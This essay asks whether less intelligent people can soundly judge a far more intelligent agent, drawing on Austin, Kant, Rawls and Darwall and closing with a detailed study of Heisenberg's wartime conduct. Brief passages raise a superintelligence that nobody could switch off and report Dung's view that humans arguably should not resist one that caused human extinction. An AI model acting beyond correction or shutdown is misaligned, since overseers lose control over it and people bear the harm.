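# Can Humans Morally Judge a Far More Intelligent Agent?

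## What is being asked when a more intelligent agent is judged

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right or wrong, or that an agent deserves praise or blame for it. People constantly judge agents more intelligent than they are. Jurors who are bad with numbers convict clever fraudsters, and readers who could not follow a page of Werner Heisenberg's physics hold firm opinions about his wartime work on uranium under the Nazi regime. Hardly anyone thinks the difference in intelligence disqualifies them. But people tend to lose this confidence, and can find it absurd to say that the agent has behaved badly, when the agent is a god, a far more capable descendant of humanity, or a superintelligence, meaning an agent that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

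An exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog shows a strong form of the hesitation to judge a more intelligent agent. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson argued that education improves people's goals as well as their power to reach them. A reader, hnau, asked him to consider an intelligence that understands everything, without inconsistency or illusion, and needs nothing from anyone. Aaronson asked, half in jest, whether he shouldn't want to stop existing, or at least want to want it, if such an intelligence concluded that he ought not to exist. The reader disagreed, replying that if the universe does not care about us, so much the worse for the universe. Aaronson then asked how anyone could call the intelligence wrong without taking back the assumption that it understands everything.

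The reader responds with defiance, which is not yet a moral judgement, since a person can resist a conclusion without thinking it mistaken. Aaronson also did not believe that history offers real examples of his puzzle. The Nazis claimed scientific grounds for marking the Jews for destruction, but he thought the process was about as far from science or reason as anything could be.

Some of the hesitation to judge a more intelligent agent is about the judge. The parity requirement is the claim that only someone at least roughly as intelligent as an agent can soundly judge it morally. Some of the hesitation is about the agent, and comes from a suspicion that great intellectual superiority exempts it from moral criticism. These claims are separate, because the parity requirement would still allow a second superintelligence to condemn the first, while an exemption would leave even the agent's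 equals with nothing to condemn.

### Four verdicts

To "judge" someone can mean several things. Say a brilliant surgeon, the best in the country, operates after drinking a good deal of wine at lunch, and the patient comes to harm. A critic may conclude that the act was wrong, or that the surgeon is to blame for it. The critic may go further and judge her character, for instance as reckless or vain about her skill. A further question is whether this particular critic may reproach her.

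In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that people conflate two of these verdicts under the word "blame". Blaming a man for breaking a vase sometimes means disapproving of the breaking, which he clearly did. At other times everyone agrees that the breaking was bad, and the question is how far he was responsible. He can answer disapproval with a justification, a reason that makes the act right or permissible. He can answer the charge of responsibility with an excuse, a fact such as ignorance or duress that reduces blame for an act that is still wrong. In Austin's example, someone who drops a tea-tray can justify it by saying "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp".

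The surgeon has a justification if the patient was bleeding to death on an island and no sober surgeon could have arrived in time. Operating was then the right thing to do, even though she was drunk. She has an excuse if somebody spiked her fruit juice and she mistook the dizziness for the start of a cold. She still should not have been operating drunk, but much of the blame moves to whoever spiked the juice. Excuses seldom remove all the blame. As Austin put it, the average one gets us only "out of the fire into the frying pan". Perhaps a surgeon who feels dizzy should stop, whatever the cause.

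The boundary between justification and excuse is disputed. Suppose the surgeon on the island believed, on good evidence, that nobody else could come, but a sober colleague was in fact parking outside. In *Justifications and Excuses* (2004), Marcia Baron asks whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief is justified or only excused. She traces part of the disagreement to whether justification is primarily about agents or about actions, and she leans towards agents. If a justification has to make the act itself right, as in the definition above, the surgeon has only an excuse.

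An act can also be plainly wrong while it remains unclear whether anyone is to blame for it. In *What Is an Excuse?*, Erin Kelly holds that blame traces a wrong to a lasting part of the person's character or dispositions, and she does not reduce the judgement that an act was wrong to the judgement that someone is blameworthy. Her account ties blame closely to character, but the two are still worth separating, because one drunken operation in a surgeon's otherwise careful career supports a judgement of that act much better than a judgement of her whole character.

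Deciding that someone deserves blame also differs from actually blaming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (Tognazzini and Coates, 2014) groups theories by whether they treat blame as a judgement, an emotion such as resentment, a judgement combined with a desire or a change of attitude, or anything that functions as protest. Most people can conclude that Nero deserves blame for burning Rome, if he did burn it, without resenting him. Defenders of the emotional theories reply that these people judge Nero blameworthy but do not blame him. Humans may likewise be unable to resent a mind very remote from their own, but their judgement that it deserves blame would still stand.

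The last verdict concerns standing to blame, a critic's entitlement to blame someone, which hypocrisy or complicity may weaken even when the criticism is true. The anaesthetist who kept refilling the surgeon's glass is badly placed to reproach her, and so is the colleague who did the same thing last month. Patrick Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* starts from what nearly everyone accepts, that not just anyone is in a position to blame a blameworthy person. It explains both hypocrisy and complicity as signs that the critic lacks commitment to the norm. Some philosophers doubt that anyone ever loses standing in this way. Whether or not they are right, the most important point here is the philosopher G. A. Cohen's, reported by Tognazzini and Coates, that a person who retorts "where do you get off criticizing me for that?" neither denies nor affirms that the criticism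 is sound.

The retort "who are you to judge?" is ambiguous. It can mean that the critic has also done wrong and so lacks standing, although a hypocrite may still be an excellent judge of a vice he shares. It can also mean that the critic is not intelligent enough to reach the right verdict, which is an informal version of the parity requirement.

### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

In its most minimal sense, intelligence is skill at reaching goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), define it as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without specifying the goals. Aristotle described a similar ability in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which he called cleverness. He considered it praiseworthy when the goal was noble and mere smartness when the goal was bad. He thought practical wisdom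 required cleverness but was not the same thing.

People may also call an agent more intelligent because it is better at knowing what is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), argues that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions more accurately than humans, but only insofar as those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. Austin had a more everyday reason for distinguishing moral insight from cleverness. A commander can have excellent information and principles and still make a disastrous plan because he fails to see what the situation calls for. Austin suspected that the same failure was behind a good deal of thoughtlessness in civilian life, and suggested that a course of E. M. Forster's novels might change how we see things without making us cleverer.

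An agent may also be better at doing what is right. The surgeon who drinks at lunch knows the rule against it and drinks anyway. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), argues that a machine could likewise know which goal is morally adequate and still pursue a different one. He is defending Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

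Definitions of superintelligence can blur these meanings. Bostrom's includes "general wisdom" among the things at which a superintelligence vastly outperforms people. This wisdom cannot guarantee good behaviour, though the word suggests it, because a page later he describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips.

The answer to Aaronson's question depends on what the intelligence means by "you should not exist." He stipulated that it understands everything, which settles only what it knows. If the sentence states its considered moral belief, then by stipulation the belief is true and the person has no reply. If the sentence only announces what the intelligence plans to do, someone can call the plan wrong without claiming that the intelligence believes anything false.

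### Five questions a judgement must answer

A full moral judgement of anyone, from the surgeon upwards, has to answer five questions.

1. What did the agent do, and what did it know and intend? Tognazzini and Coates note that blame has to meet some standard of evidence even when its target really is blameworthy, though "beyond reasonable doubt" may ask too much outside a courtroom. In the surgeon's case a blood test and the testimony of a nurse go a long way.

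2. Is the agent answerable, that is, able to recognise and act on moral reasons, and so a fit target of moral demands and blame? Being answerable implies no fault. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, responsibility means only that others can reasonably expect the person to respond for the act, and culpability is a further matter. Earthquakes and mosquitoes fail the test. Small children and psychopaths are hard cases, because they can do things that look cruel while perhaps lacking a grasp of moral norms. People may still protect themselves from an agent that fails it.

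3. By what standard is the act wrong? With the surgeon nobody stops to ask, because she, the patient and the hospital all accept that surgeons should be sober. Where the agent is not human, the critic has to say which standard applies to it and why.

4. Does the agent's defence hold? The defence may be a justification or an excuse, and both have limits. Austin remarks that a man may plead that he trod on a snail inadvertently, but not on a baby: he ought to look where he is putting his feet.

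5. May this critic blame the agent? Here the critic's own record comes in, along with the possibility that the matter is none of the critic's business. A bad answer disqualifies the critic as a source of reproach and leaves the answers to the other four questions where they were.

### Four forms of the exemption claim

An agent can be beyond punishment without being exempt from moral criticism. Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* contrasts justifications and excuses, which exculpate, with diplomatic immunity, which does not. A diplomat who runs over a cyclist may escape prosecution, but he is as open to moral criticism as any other driver who did the same. A superintelligence that nobody could punish or switch off would have this kind of immunity on a much larger scale, but its power alone would not make its acts any less wrong. The exemption claim is that superior intellect puts an agent beyond sound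 moral criticism, and its defenders can mean at least four things by that.

People who say that humans cannot judge a far more intelligent agent may mean that the agent is outside morality. On this view, moral demands do not apply to it, so its acts are neither right nor wrong, however much they hurt. Philosophers usually grant such exemptions to creatures that lack some capacity, such as infants. This agent has more than enough capacity, so defenders of the view need to explain why having more should exempt it just as having less exempts an infant.

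Or they can mean that the agent has its own standard. It has duties and may fail in them, but they are not human duties, so a critic who judges it by human duties is using the wrong standard. An admirer of the surgeon makes a similar claim on a smaller scale by saying that the rule about drink exists for ordinary hands and that a different rule applies to hers.

A third defence is that the human standard still applies, but the agent knows better how to use it. Where its verdict and the critic's differ, the critic is probably wrong. This relies on the sense of intelligence in which a superior mind has superior moral knowledge. It encourages moral deference, which means adopting another's moral view because they hold it, without seeing the reasons oneself. Dung allows for this even in an extreme case, writing that if a superintelligence brought about human extinction because that was the morally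 best thing to do, humans arguably should not resist.

The remaining defence is that the agent's reasons are hidden from its critics. There may be a justification that human beings have not found, or could not understand even if it were explained, so their failure to see one is weak evidence that none exists. The surgeon's admirer would say that she saw something in the patient that morning that nobody else in the theatre was able to see. This defence is easy to confuse with the claim that the agent knows better, which would give critics who accepted it a reason to adopt the agent's view. Critics who accept only that its reasons may be hidden should suspend judgement, and may still suspect the worst.

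A defender cannot consistently hold all four claims about the same act, but can offer them as alternatives in case some fail. If no moral demand applies to the agent, it has nothing to justify, so hidden justifications are irrelevant. If it answers to a standard of its own, understanding the human standard better than humans do does not show that it has met its own.

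## Why judging an agent does not require matching its intelligence

The parity requirement is false if even one person can soundly judge someone much more intelligent. Heisenberg is a good test case, because he helped found quantum mechanics and most of his critics know little physics.

1. If the parity requirement is true, nobody of ordinary ability can soundly judge Heisenberg morally.
2. Some people of ordinary ability can soundly judge Heisenberg morally, at least on some points.
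3. So the parity requirement is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the requirement has to deny one of them. Premise 1 mostly restates the requirement and adds that ordinary people were far less intelligent than Heisenberg. Premise 2 is the more substantive claim, and it depends on what "soundly" means. Here a judgement is sound if the verdict is correct and the judge holds it for reasons that support it. Someone who condemns Heisenberg only because he dislikes Bavarians does not judge him soundly, even if the verdict is correct.

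Premise 2 is also compatible with Heisenberg having done nothing wrong. A historian who concludes that he behaved acceptably has judged him, and so has a former student who thinks he was brave. The parity requirement would disqualify both of them along with his accusers. If there is a correct answer to whether some particular thing he did was wrong, and people of ordinary ability have taken both sides, then some of them have the correct answer. This leaves open whether any of them could hold it for good reasons.

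### What a judge needs

Imagine a brilliant actuary runs an investment fund. He values its holdings with a model that perhaps forty people in the country could check, and none of them is on the jury at his trial. For six years he told his clients that their money was in government bonds, but he had spent it on a vineyard. The prosecution shows the jurors his letters to the clients, the bank transfers to the vineyard, and a message asking his brother how much longer they can keep it up.

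The jurors need the morally relevant facts, which here are what he told the clients and what he knew at the time. They also need to understand why it is wrong to take people's savings by lying to them, which most of them have understood since childhood. They don't need to be able to build the model or devise the scheme themselves.

Recognising a wrong usually takes less intelligence than devising it. The actuary had to invent returns that looked natural, guess what the auditors would ask, and keep six years of stories consistent. A juror only has to compare a letter with a bank statement. Similarly, it can be extremely hard to work out which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together, but anyone can check a proposed answer by doing the multiplication on paper.

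The asymmetry helps only once the jury has the evidence. Somebody had to find the transfers, and an accountant probably had to explain them, so the jurors rely on people with skills they lack. It is hard for a layperson to tell a good expert from a bad one. A cleverer actuary might also have left no transfers to find. The jury would then wrongly acquit him because it lacked a fact, not because it failed to understand lying.

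The parity requirement is much more plausible for judgements of performance. A beginner at chess often can't tell whether a grandmaster's sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder, and a referee for one of Heisenberg's papers had to know the physics. Some moral judgements depend partly on performance. Anyone can see that a surgeon should not operate drunk, but a critic needs another surgeon's opinion to say that she was careless in where she cut. That second surgeon must be competent but may be much less gifted than the one being judged.

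### Kant on ordinary judges

Immanuel Kant thought that moral judgement did not depend on unusual intelligence. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he counts intelligence and wit among the gifts that can become "extremely bad and mischievous" when the will that uses them is not good. He also thought that someone with little experience of the world could work out whether a lying promise is permissible by asking whether everyone could adopt the same policy.

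In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant contrasts duty with the pursuit of happiness. What will make people happy depends on experience and on each person's point of view, so it yields only rough general rules, whereas he thought anyone could see what duty requires. This helps explain why he could trust ordinary judges so much. A consequentialist, who holds that the rightness of an act depends on its results, will disagree with him here. If the rightness of Heisenberg's choices depends on what would have happened had he chosen differently, the critic has to work that out, and a more intelligent person may be better at it. Unlike Heisenberg at the time, the critic knows how the war ended. That helps in judging what his choices led to, but much less in deciding how far to blame him for what he couldn't foresee.

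Kant thought that ordinary people have the capacity to judge morally but often misuse it. In the preface to the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (a newer translation of the *Fundamental Principles*), he warns that morals stay open to all sorts of corruption as long as people lack a supreme norm for judging them correctly. This view is enough to support premise 2, which needs only some sound judgements.

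Kant claimed that the practical use of common human reason confirms one of his most complex arguments, which relies on the standpoint of a free agent who acts on reasons. In *How can Common Rational Capacities Confirm the Correctness of the Deduction*, Sticker (2014) argues that people with no philosophical training think this standpoint is possible and adopt it whenever they reason as though they were free. If Sticker is right, people can help confirm an argument that most of them could never have constructed. This does not show that they judge particular acts well.

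Kant's remarks on respect are closer to the Heisenberg case. Kant repeats a line he attributes to the French writer Fontenelle, "I bow before a great man, but my mind does not bow." He adds that his mind does bow, whether he likes it or not, before a humble, plain man he sees is more upright than himself. Rank and talent can earn admiration or astonishment, but they don't determine how much moral respect someone deserves. Kant is also judging someone morally better than himself. If that judgment is sound, a judge need not be as good as the person judged, let alone as clever.

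Kant uses Voltaire as an example of someone whose talents and character earn different verdicts. When ordinary admirers think they have learned that Voltaire's character was bad, they lose all respect for him, while a true scholar still respects his talents. Kant is describing how people react, and he doesn't say that the admirers had good evidence, so they may have relied on gossip. But the example makes sense only if people can form a view of Voltaire's character without being able to write like him.

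In the same pages, Kant observed that people feel humbled by the example of someone better than themselves and look for faults in that person to make up for it, sometimes even when the person is dead. He was thinking mainly of moral examples, but he allowed that great talent can also feel like a reproach when it seems to come from hard work. Some of Heisenberg's critics may have enjoyed finding fault with him for this reason. That possibility is a reason to check their evidence more carefully, though envy would not make them wrong.

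### Rawls and Darwall on equal standing

If judging takes some minimum of competence, does that minimum rise with the intelligence of the agent being judged? John Rawls offers a useful model in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asks what could entitle people to equal justice when their abilities differ so much. He answers that it is moral personality, meaning the capacity for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice, at least to a minimum degree. He compares this to being inside a circle, where some points are closer to the centre than others but all are equally inside.

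Rawls was explaining who has a claim to justice, not who can judge well. He accepted that some people apply principles of justice more skillfully than others, and that this may suit them to particular offices. But on his account, everyone whose capacity reaches a certain minimum is entitled to the same justice, however much they differ above it. Competence to judge the actuary could also depend on reaching a minimum. An experienced judge might handle a complicated fraud better than a juror does, but both can soundly conclude that he lied to his clients, and both could still do so if he turned out to be twice as clever as they had supposed.

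The weak point of the comparison is that some cases are harder to judge than others. If more intelligent agents tend to do things that are harder to understand, the minimum intelligence needed to judge them could rise with their own, and nothing in Rawls rules this out.

Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that people have the authority to make demands of each other as free and rational members of a moral community, and that this authority does not come from superior knowledge. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. She can point out that her pain is bad, as any bystander could, or she can demand that he get off. The demand presupposes that she has the authority to make it and that he is accountable to her. She would still have that authority if he were far more intelligent than she is.

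A person can have this authority and still judge wrongly, for example by misunderstanding an explanation they were entitled to demand. Whether their judgement is sound depends on the facts and the reasons. Darwall's account is therefore most useful against the idea that less intelligent people have no standing to hold a genius to account.

### Does the argument beg the question?

A defender of the parity requirement can object that premise 2 assumes what is in dispute. Someone who thinks ordinary people can't soundly judge Heisenberg won't accept the premise that some of them can.

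This complaint fails because people accept judgements like premise 2 for ordinary reasons, before they have heard of the requirement, and not just from a wish to refute it. Imagine a physicist of Heisenberg's ability who denounces a colleague to the secret police because he wants the colleague's flat. Letters prove both the denunciation and the motive. It is very hard to believe that the building's caretaker, who has read the letters, can't soundly conclude that the denunciation was wrong. A defender of the requirement has to say that the caretaker can't, and needs a reason more convincing than the caretaker's. An invented case is enough here because the requirement is a claim about what anyone could soundly judge, whatever Heisenberg really did.

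The parity requirement also has the ugly consequence that the people clever wrongdoers can most easily exploit are the least able to know that anyone has wronged them. Suppose a carer steals the savings of a man with a learning disability. She is far more intelligent than he is, but he understands money and ownership well enough to know that she took his savings and should not have. On the parity requirement, he can't soundly judge that she wronged him, although a cleverer neighbour could.

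A defender might object instead that people often judge the eminent badly. They rely on rumour, forget what could not have been known at the time, and may be envious. These faults do make many judgements of Heisenberg unsound, but they do not show that all are, and they are also common in judgements between equals. Denying that any moral judgement is ever sound would mean rejecting premise 2, but it would also disqualify Heisenberg's intellectual equals, so it does not support the claim that a judge must match the intelligence of the person judged.

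### Was Heisenberg superior only in physics?

Another reply is that the verdict on Heisenberg is correct but proves little. Heisenberg was far ahead of his critics in physics, but perhaps he understood loyalty, fear or cruelty only about as well as they did. If so, his critics were his equals in the respect that mattered, and the case doesn't test the parity requirement.

This reply has considerable merit, but it gives up the original requirement, which asks for rough equality of intelligence even when the agent's extra intelligence is irrelevant. Anyone who makes the reply has accepted that a judge needs competence in what bears on the verdict, as the fraud trial suggested. What remains is the narrower requirement that a judge roughly match the agent in morally relevant understanding. An agent that is ahead of its judges in everything, including that understanding, might still be beyond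 their ability to judge.

John von Neumann is a better test of the narrower requirement because his intelligence was broad. He did important work in mathematics, quantum theory, economics and computer design. A reader of Aaronson's blog, gmoo, recalled that von Neumann had argued for a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which would have killed millions of people, and doubted that he was a good example of morality and intellect going together. The reader was judging von Neumann morally, presumably without claiming to be as intelligent as he was.

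How well a critic can judge von Neumann depends on whether the criticism rests on a moral principle or a prediction. A critic who holds that nobody may kill millions of civilians to prevent a war that might never come is relying on a moral principle, and von Neumann's mathematical ability gives him no special authority over it. But if his defence was that war was certain and would be far worse if it came later, he was predicting how two opponents would behave. That is close to game theory, a subject he helped to found, so a critic who disputes the prediction is arguing where von Neumann was strongest. Hindsight helps the critic, since the Soviet Union ended without a nuclear war, but a reasonable prediction can still turn out false.

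A more intelligent agent can be ahead of its judge in two ways. It may have used its intelligence to work out how to do what it did, as the actuary did, in which case the judge can often ignore that intelligence once the facts are known. Or its defence may depend on something that only a comparable intelligence could assess. Heisenberg's case is partly of this second kind, because when a verdict depends on what he believed about the physics of a bomb, his critics have to rely on other physicists.

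### What the counterexample leaves standing

The parity requirement implies that any substantial gap in intelligence disqualifies the judge, so one sound judgement of Heisenberg by an ordinary critic is enough to refute it. The example does not refute the more cautious claim that a large enough gap disqualifies the judge. Suppose, as a simplification, that intelligence can be placed on a single scale, and let *h* be the gap between an ordinary critic and Heisenberg. If there is some gap *t* beyond which nobody can soundly judge, the example shows only that *t* is at least as large as *h*. It gives little reason to think that people can soundly judge an agent when the gap is much larger than *h*.

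Repeating the argument one step at a time would not help. Even if an ordinary person can judge Heisenberg, and Heisenberg could judge someone as far above him in intelligence as he is above her, it doesn't follow that she could judge that third person. She might take Heisenberg's word, but then she would be relying on his judgement and would need some reason to trust it.

Aaronson anticipated this kind of objection when he compared people who fear superintelligence to school bullies who pick on clever children. He expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence may kill everyone, to answer that the gap between the French mathematician Évariste Galois and an average bully is microscopic next to the gap between a superintelligence and Galois. If that is right, the gap between Heisenberg and his critics is microscopic too, and their success in judging him is very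 little evidence that humans can judge a superintelligence.

But the size of the gap is not enough to support the cautious claim. In the cases so far, a judge fails because they lack the relevant facts or can't grasp or weigh the reasons, and either can happen without a gap in intelligence. Even a very able historian can't soundly judge a village postmaster if every document about him has burned. So someone who thinks a large enough gap disqualifies every judge has to explain why, past some point, the facts or the reasons would always be out of reach.

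Humans might be unable to judge a far more intelligent agent because they could not understand its values. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson reports that Faggella, his interviewer, expected the moral values of a future artificial intelligence to be as far beyond humans as human values are beyond a sea snail. Aaronson replied that he would not pass moral judgement on what, by assumption, he couldn't understand. Yet he had listed Heisenberg as a rare exception to his rule that academics who became Nazis were second-rate, though the historical record complicates that description of Heisenberg. These positions are consistent, because he withheld judgement on the grounds that he could not understand the values. He also doubted that greater intelligence would have to make values so alien. He thought that something like the Golden Rule, treating others as one would wish to be treated,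 might be as universal as the fact that 5 is prime.

A commenter on the same post, Tu, also doubted that a superintelligence would have ethical principles humans could never understand. Tu saw ethics as an attempt to reduce complicated decisions to a few basic considerations, and thought a superior mind might just be better at finding what satisfies them. That seems plausible, but understanding an agent's principles may not be enough to judge its actions. Strong chess players know the rules and can still fail to see why a computer made a particular move.

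## Judging Heisenberg's conduct under the Nazi regime

Werner Heisenberg never joined the Nazi Party, and in 1937 an SS newspaper threatened him with a concentration camp. He was also a leading scientist in Germany's wartime uranium project, and he lectured in occupied countries on behalf of the Reich. People have argued about his conduct since 1945. Judging it means answering the five questions: what he did, whether he was answerable for it, by what standard it was wrong, whether his defence holds, and who may blame him.

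### What Heisenberg did

Hitler came to power in January 1933, when Heisenberg was thirty-one and a professor at Leipzig. The regime soon began dismissing Jews and political opponents from the universities, including many of Heisenberg's students and colleagues. He stayed in Germany. The American Institute of Physics's online biography describes him as a patriot for German culture who apparently felt a duty to save what he could of decent German science. Heisenberg recalled that Max Planck, the elder statesman of German physics, told him to think of the time after the catastrophe.

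On 15 July 1937 the SS newspaper *Das Schwarze Korps* printed an article calling Heisenberg a "white Jew", meaning a non-Jewish German who taught Einstein's kind of physics. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, through their mothers, who knew each other. The SS investigated Heisenberg for about a year before Himmler cleared him in July 1938. Himmler told a subordinate that Germany must not lose a man who could train a generation of scientists. He advised Heisenberg to separate a physicist's results from the physicist's politics.

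In *A Historical Perspective on Copenhagen* (Physics Today, 2000), the historian David Cassidy argues that after this affair Heisenberg became even more convinced that he had to compromise to remain in Germany. He took each new post and each permission to travel as further evidence that the regime was rehabilitating both him and modern theoretical physics.

Heisenberg could have left Germany in the summer of 1939, when he was visiting the United States and colleagues there urged him to stay. Two weeks after the war began, Heisenberg (1939) wrote to his former mentor, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, that he had gone back "because I belong here".

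The German army drafted him that month to do research. Chemists in Berlin had recently discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and the army wanted to know whether it could be used for power or a bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Fission Research (1939-1945)*, Heisenberg "seized the initiative" and sent the army a secret two-part survey within three months. He ran a small reactor group in Leipzig and advised a larger one in Berlin until 1942, when he took charge of the Berlin institute.

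According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, Heisenberg and other physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942 that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. The historian Mark Walker found in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) that Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, had decided more than half a year earlier to keep the work at laboratory scale. His finding contradicts a common account, also given in the online collection, that the project ended at the meeting with Speer. Work on a reactor continued to the end of the war, but the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

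Heisenberg also travelled to occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, where he lectured at a German cultural institute and met Bohr privately. Cassidy counts at least ten other wartime visits abroad, and reports Walker's finding that Heisenberg explicitly represented the German office for cultural propaganda on his visits to occupied countries. He went to Budapest in 1941 and 1942 (Cassidy calls the city occupied, though Hungary was then Germany's ally). In October 1943 he went to the Netherlands, just after the Germans had deported many Dutch Jews to Auschwitz. According to a Dutch colleague, he said there that democracy lacked the energy to rule Europe, which left only Germany and Russia, and that German leadership "would be the lesser evil". That December he stayed in Kraków as the guest of Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland.

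The Allies captured Heisenberg at the end of the war. From 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 they held him and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations.

Historians needed years in the archives to establish all this, but they did not need Heisenberg's command of physics.

This record is usually called "collaboration". At a physics symposium in Trieste in 1968, a colleague from Israel walked out as Heisenberg was about to speak, to show his contempt for a "Nazi collaborator". Heisenberg's defenders reject the word, and it does fit him awkwardly, because it usually describes people in occupied countries who worked with the occupier, and Heisenberg was a German working for his own state. We can decide whether he should have gone to Kraków without settling whether the word applies to him.

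### Did he hold back, fail or go along?

The journalist Robert Jungk did much to spread the idea that Heisenberg held back. His *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, published in German in 1956 and in English in 1958, claimed that German scientists had conspired to deny Hitler a bomb. Thomas Powers argued at much greater length in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg understood how to build a bomb and quietly steered officials away from it.

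Heisenberg had encouraged this view. In a November 1946 article, he gave what Walker considers an excellent summary of why Germany built no bomb. Until 1942 the Germans expected the war to end early and had no interest in weapons that would come too late, and after that it was clear they could not finish a bomb in time. But the article's last paragraph implied that he and his colleagues had used their influence as experts to keep the research away from weapons. Walker finds no documents to support this, and thinks it makes little sense given the rest of the article, because the scientists had no reason to prevent something they already knew would not happen before the war ended.

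The Farm Hall recordings are the best evidence of what the scientists said before they had time to prepare an account. In the excerpt that the American Institute of Physics reproduces, Heisenberg remarked after hearing about Hiroshima that they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend employing 120,000 men on the project. In context he seems to mean that they would not have dared to ask for so much on so uncertain a prospect, not that their consciences held them back. His younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker then suggested that they had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said he didn't believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* describes the explanation that emerged that August as a "self-serving story". Hahn's reaction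 supports that description, because he had been part of the project and would have gained from the story too.

Samuel Goudsmit took the opposite view. A Dutch-born American physicist whose parents had died at Auschwitz, he led the scientific side of Alsos, the intelligence mission that tracked down the German researchers. In his book *Alsos* (1947), he argued that dictatorship had ruined German science. He also claimed that Heisenberg's team thought of a bomb as a reactor running out of control and had not seriously considered plutonium as a bomb material. Paul Lawrence Rose's *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998) is harsher. It argues that Heisenberg failed because he misunderstood the physics of a bomb, that he would have built one for the regime if he could, and that he later hid both facts by claiming moral scruples.

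Goudsmit was wrong about much of the science. Walker traces the runaway-reactor idea partly to a second-hand report of November 1944 that gave the minimum mass of a bomb as eight tons, probably because the informant had confused a bomb with a reactor. German scientists had recognised by 1941 that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. Heisenberg's February 1942 talk to senior officials, available in English in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995), shows that he understood the basic ways of obtaining such material.

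Walker and Cassidy defend a third reading, that Heisenberg accommodated the Nazis without sabotaging the project or serving them out of conviction. In Cassidy's account, he wanted Germany to win the war and hoped that decent Germans could somehow get rid of Hitler afterwards. The uranium project offered him and his colleagues protection and a chance to prove that theoretical physics was useful. Heisenberg later said that the government's slogan was to make use of physics for warfare, and that the physicists had turned it round to "make use of warfare for physics".

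This third reading has the best support because it relies on wartime letters and on official papers written before anyone had a reputation to rescue, while the story of restraint depends heavily on what people said after Hiroshima. Under this reading, Heisenberg may still have done serious wrong by going along with the regime, although Cassidy's conclusion that he was "neither a hero nor a fiendish villain" can sound like an acquittal.

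Walker also noticed that Heisenberg and Goudsmit both exaggerated Heisenberg's importance, writing as though he had controlled the whole German project. Their accounts fit the popular belief that a few great scientists produce most scientific progress. Officials at Army Ordnance made the main decision, and several other scientists led important parts of the work. People who judge a genius may be especially prone to this error. If they assume that he caused whatever happened around him, they give him too much credit for Germany's failure to build a bomb or too much blame for the attempt.

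### What happened in Copenhagen

Heisenberg met Bohr privately in the week of 15 to 21 September 1941. The American Institute of Physics' *Bohr-Heisenberg Meeting* notes that nobody made a record at the time and that Bohr was clearly upset afterwards. The New York Review of Books, introducing a letter Heisenberg wrote to his wife about the visit, treats it as settled that he told Bohr atomic bombs were possible and that Germany had a programme, though people disagree about why he told him.

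After the war, Heisenberg said he had wanted to ask Bohr whether a physicist had the moral right to work on the practical use of atomic energy. Jungk printed part of a letter in which Heisenberg described the meeting. Bohr read it in the 1957 Danish edition of Jungk's book and drafted a reply that he never sent. His family released the draft in February 2002 with ten related documents.

Bohr's draft, which Rollins College has put online in English, begins with his amazement at how Heisenberg's memory had deceived him. Bohr recalled Heisenberg and Weizsäcker expressing their "definite conviction that Germany would win" and telling the Danes that it was foolish to hope otherwise or to hold back from German offers of cooperation. In Bohr's room, Heisenberg spoke vaguely but gave Bohr the firm impression that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic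 weapons. Bohr listened in silence, which Heisenberg took for shock at hearing that a bomb was possible. Bohr wrote that he had already known that, and that any shock came from learning that Germany was racing to be first.

Bohr's letter ends more kindly than most summaries suggest. He wrote that he had always believed Heisenberg and Weizsäcker arranged the visit partly to make sure he and his colleagues were unharmed and to try to help them.

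The drafts record Bohr's memory of what Heisenberg told him, which is weaker evidence than some reporters took it to be. Durrani (2002), in *New letters expose war-time secrets*, wrote that the drafts reveal Heisenberg had been working flat-out on an atomic bomb for two years. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* advises caution for good reasons. Bohr wrote the accounts released in 2002 at least sixteen years after the meeting, left them as drafts and notes, and repeatedly got the meeting's date wrong.

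The physicist Klaus Gottstein (2002), in *New insights*, considers Heisenberg's and Bohr's memories complementary. They could be, if Heisenberg hinted at moral doubts too faintly for Bohr to notice. Heisenberg's son Jochen, quoted in UNH Magazine, said that his father had spoken "between the lines" because he was under constant surveillance abroad and would have risked execution for treason by speaking openly. The danger was real, and it explains why Heisenberg might have left his doubts unspoken. It explains much less well why he would have told the Danes that Germany was bound to win.

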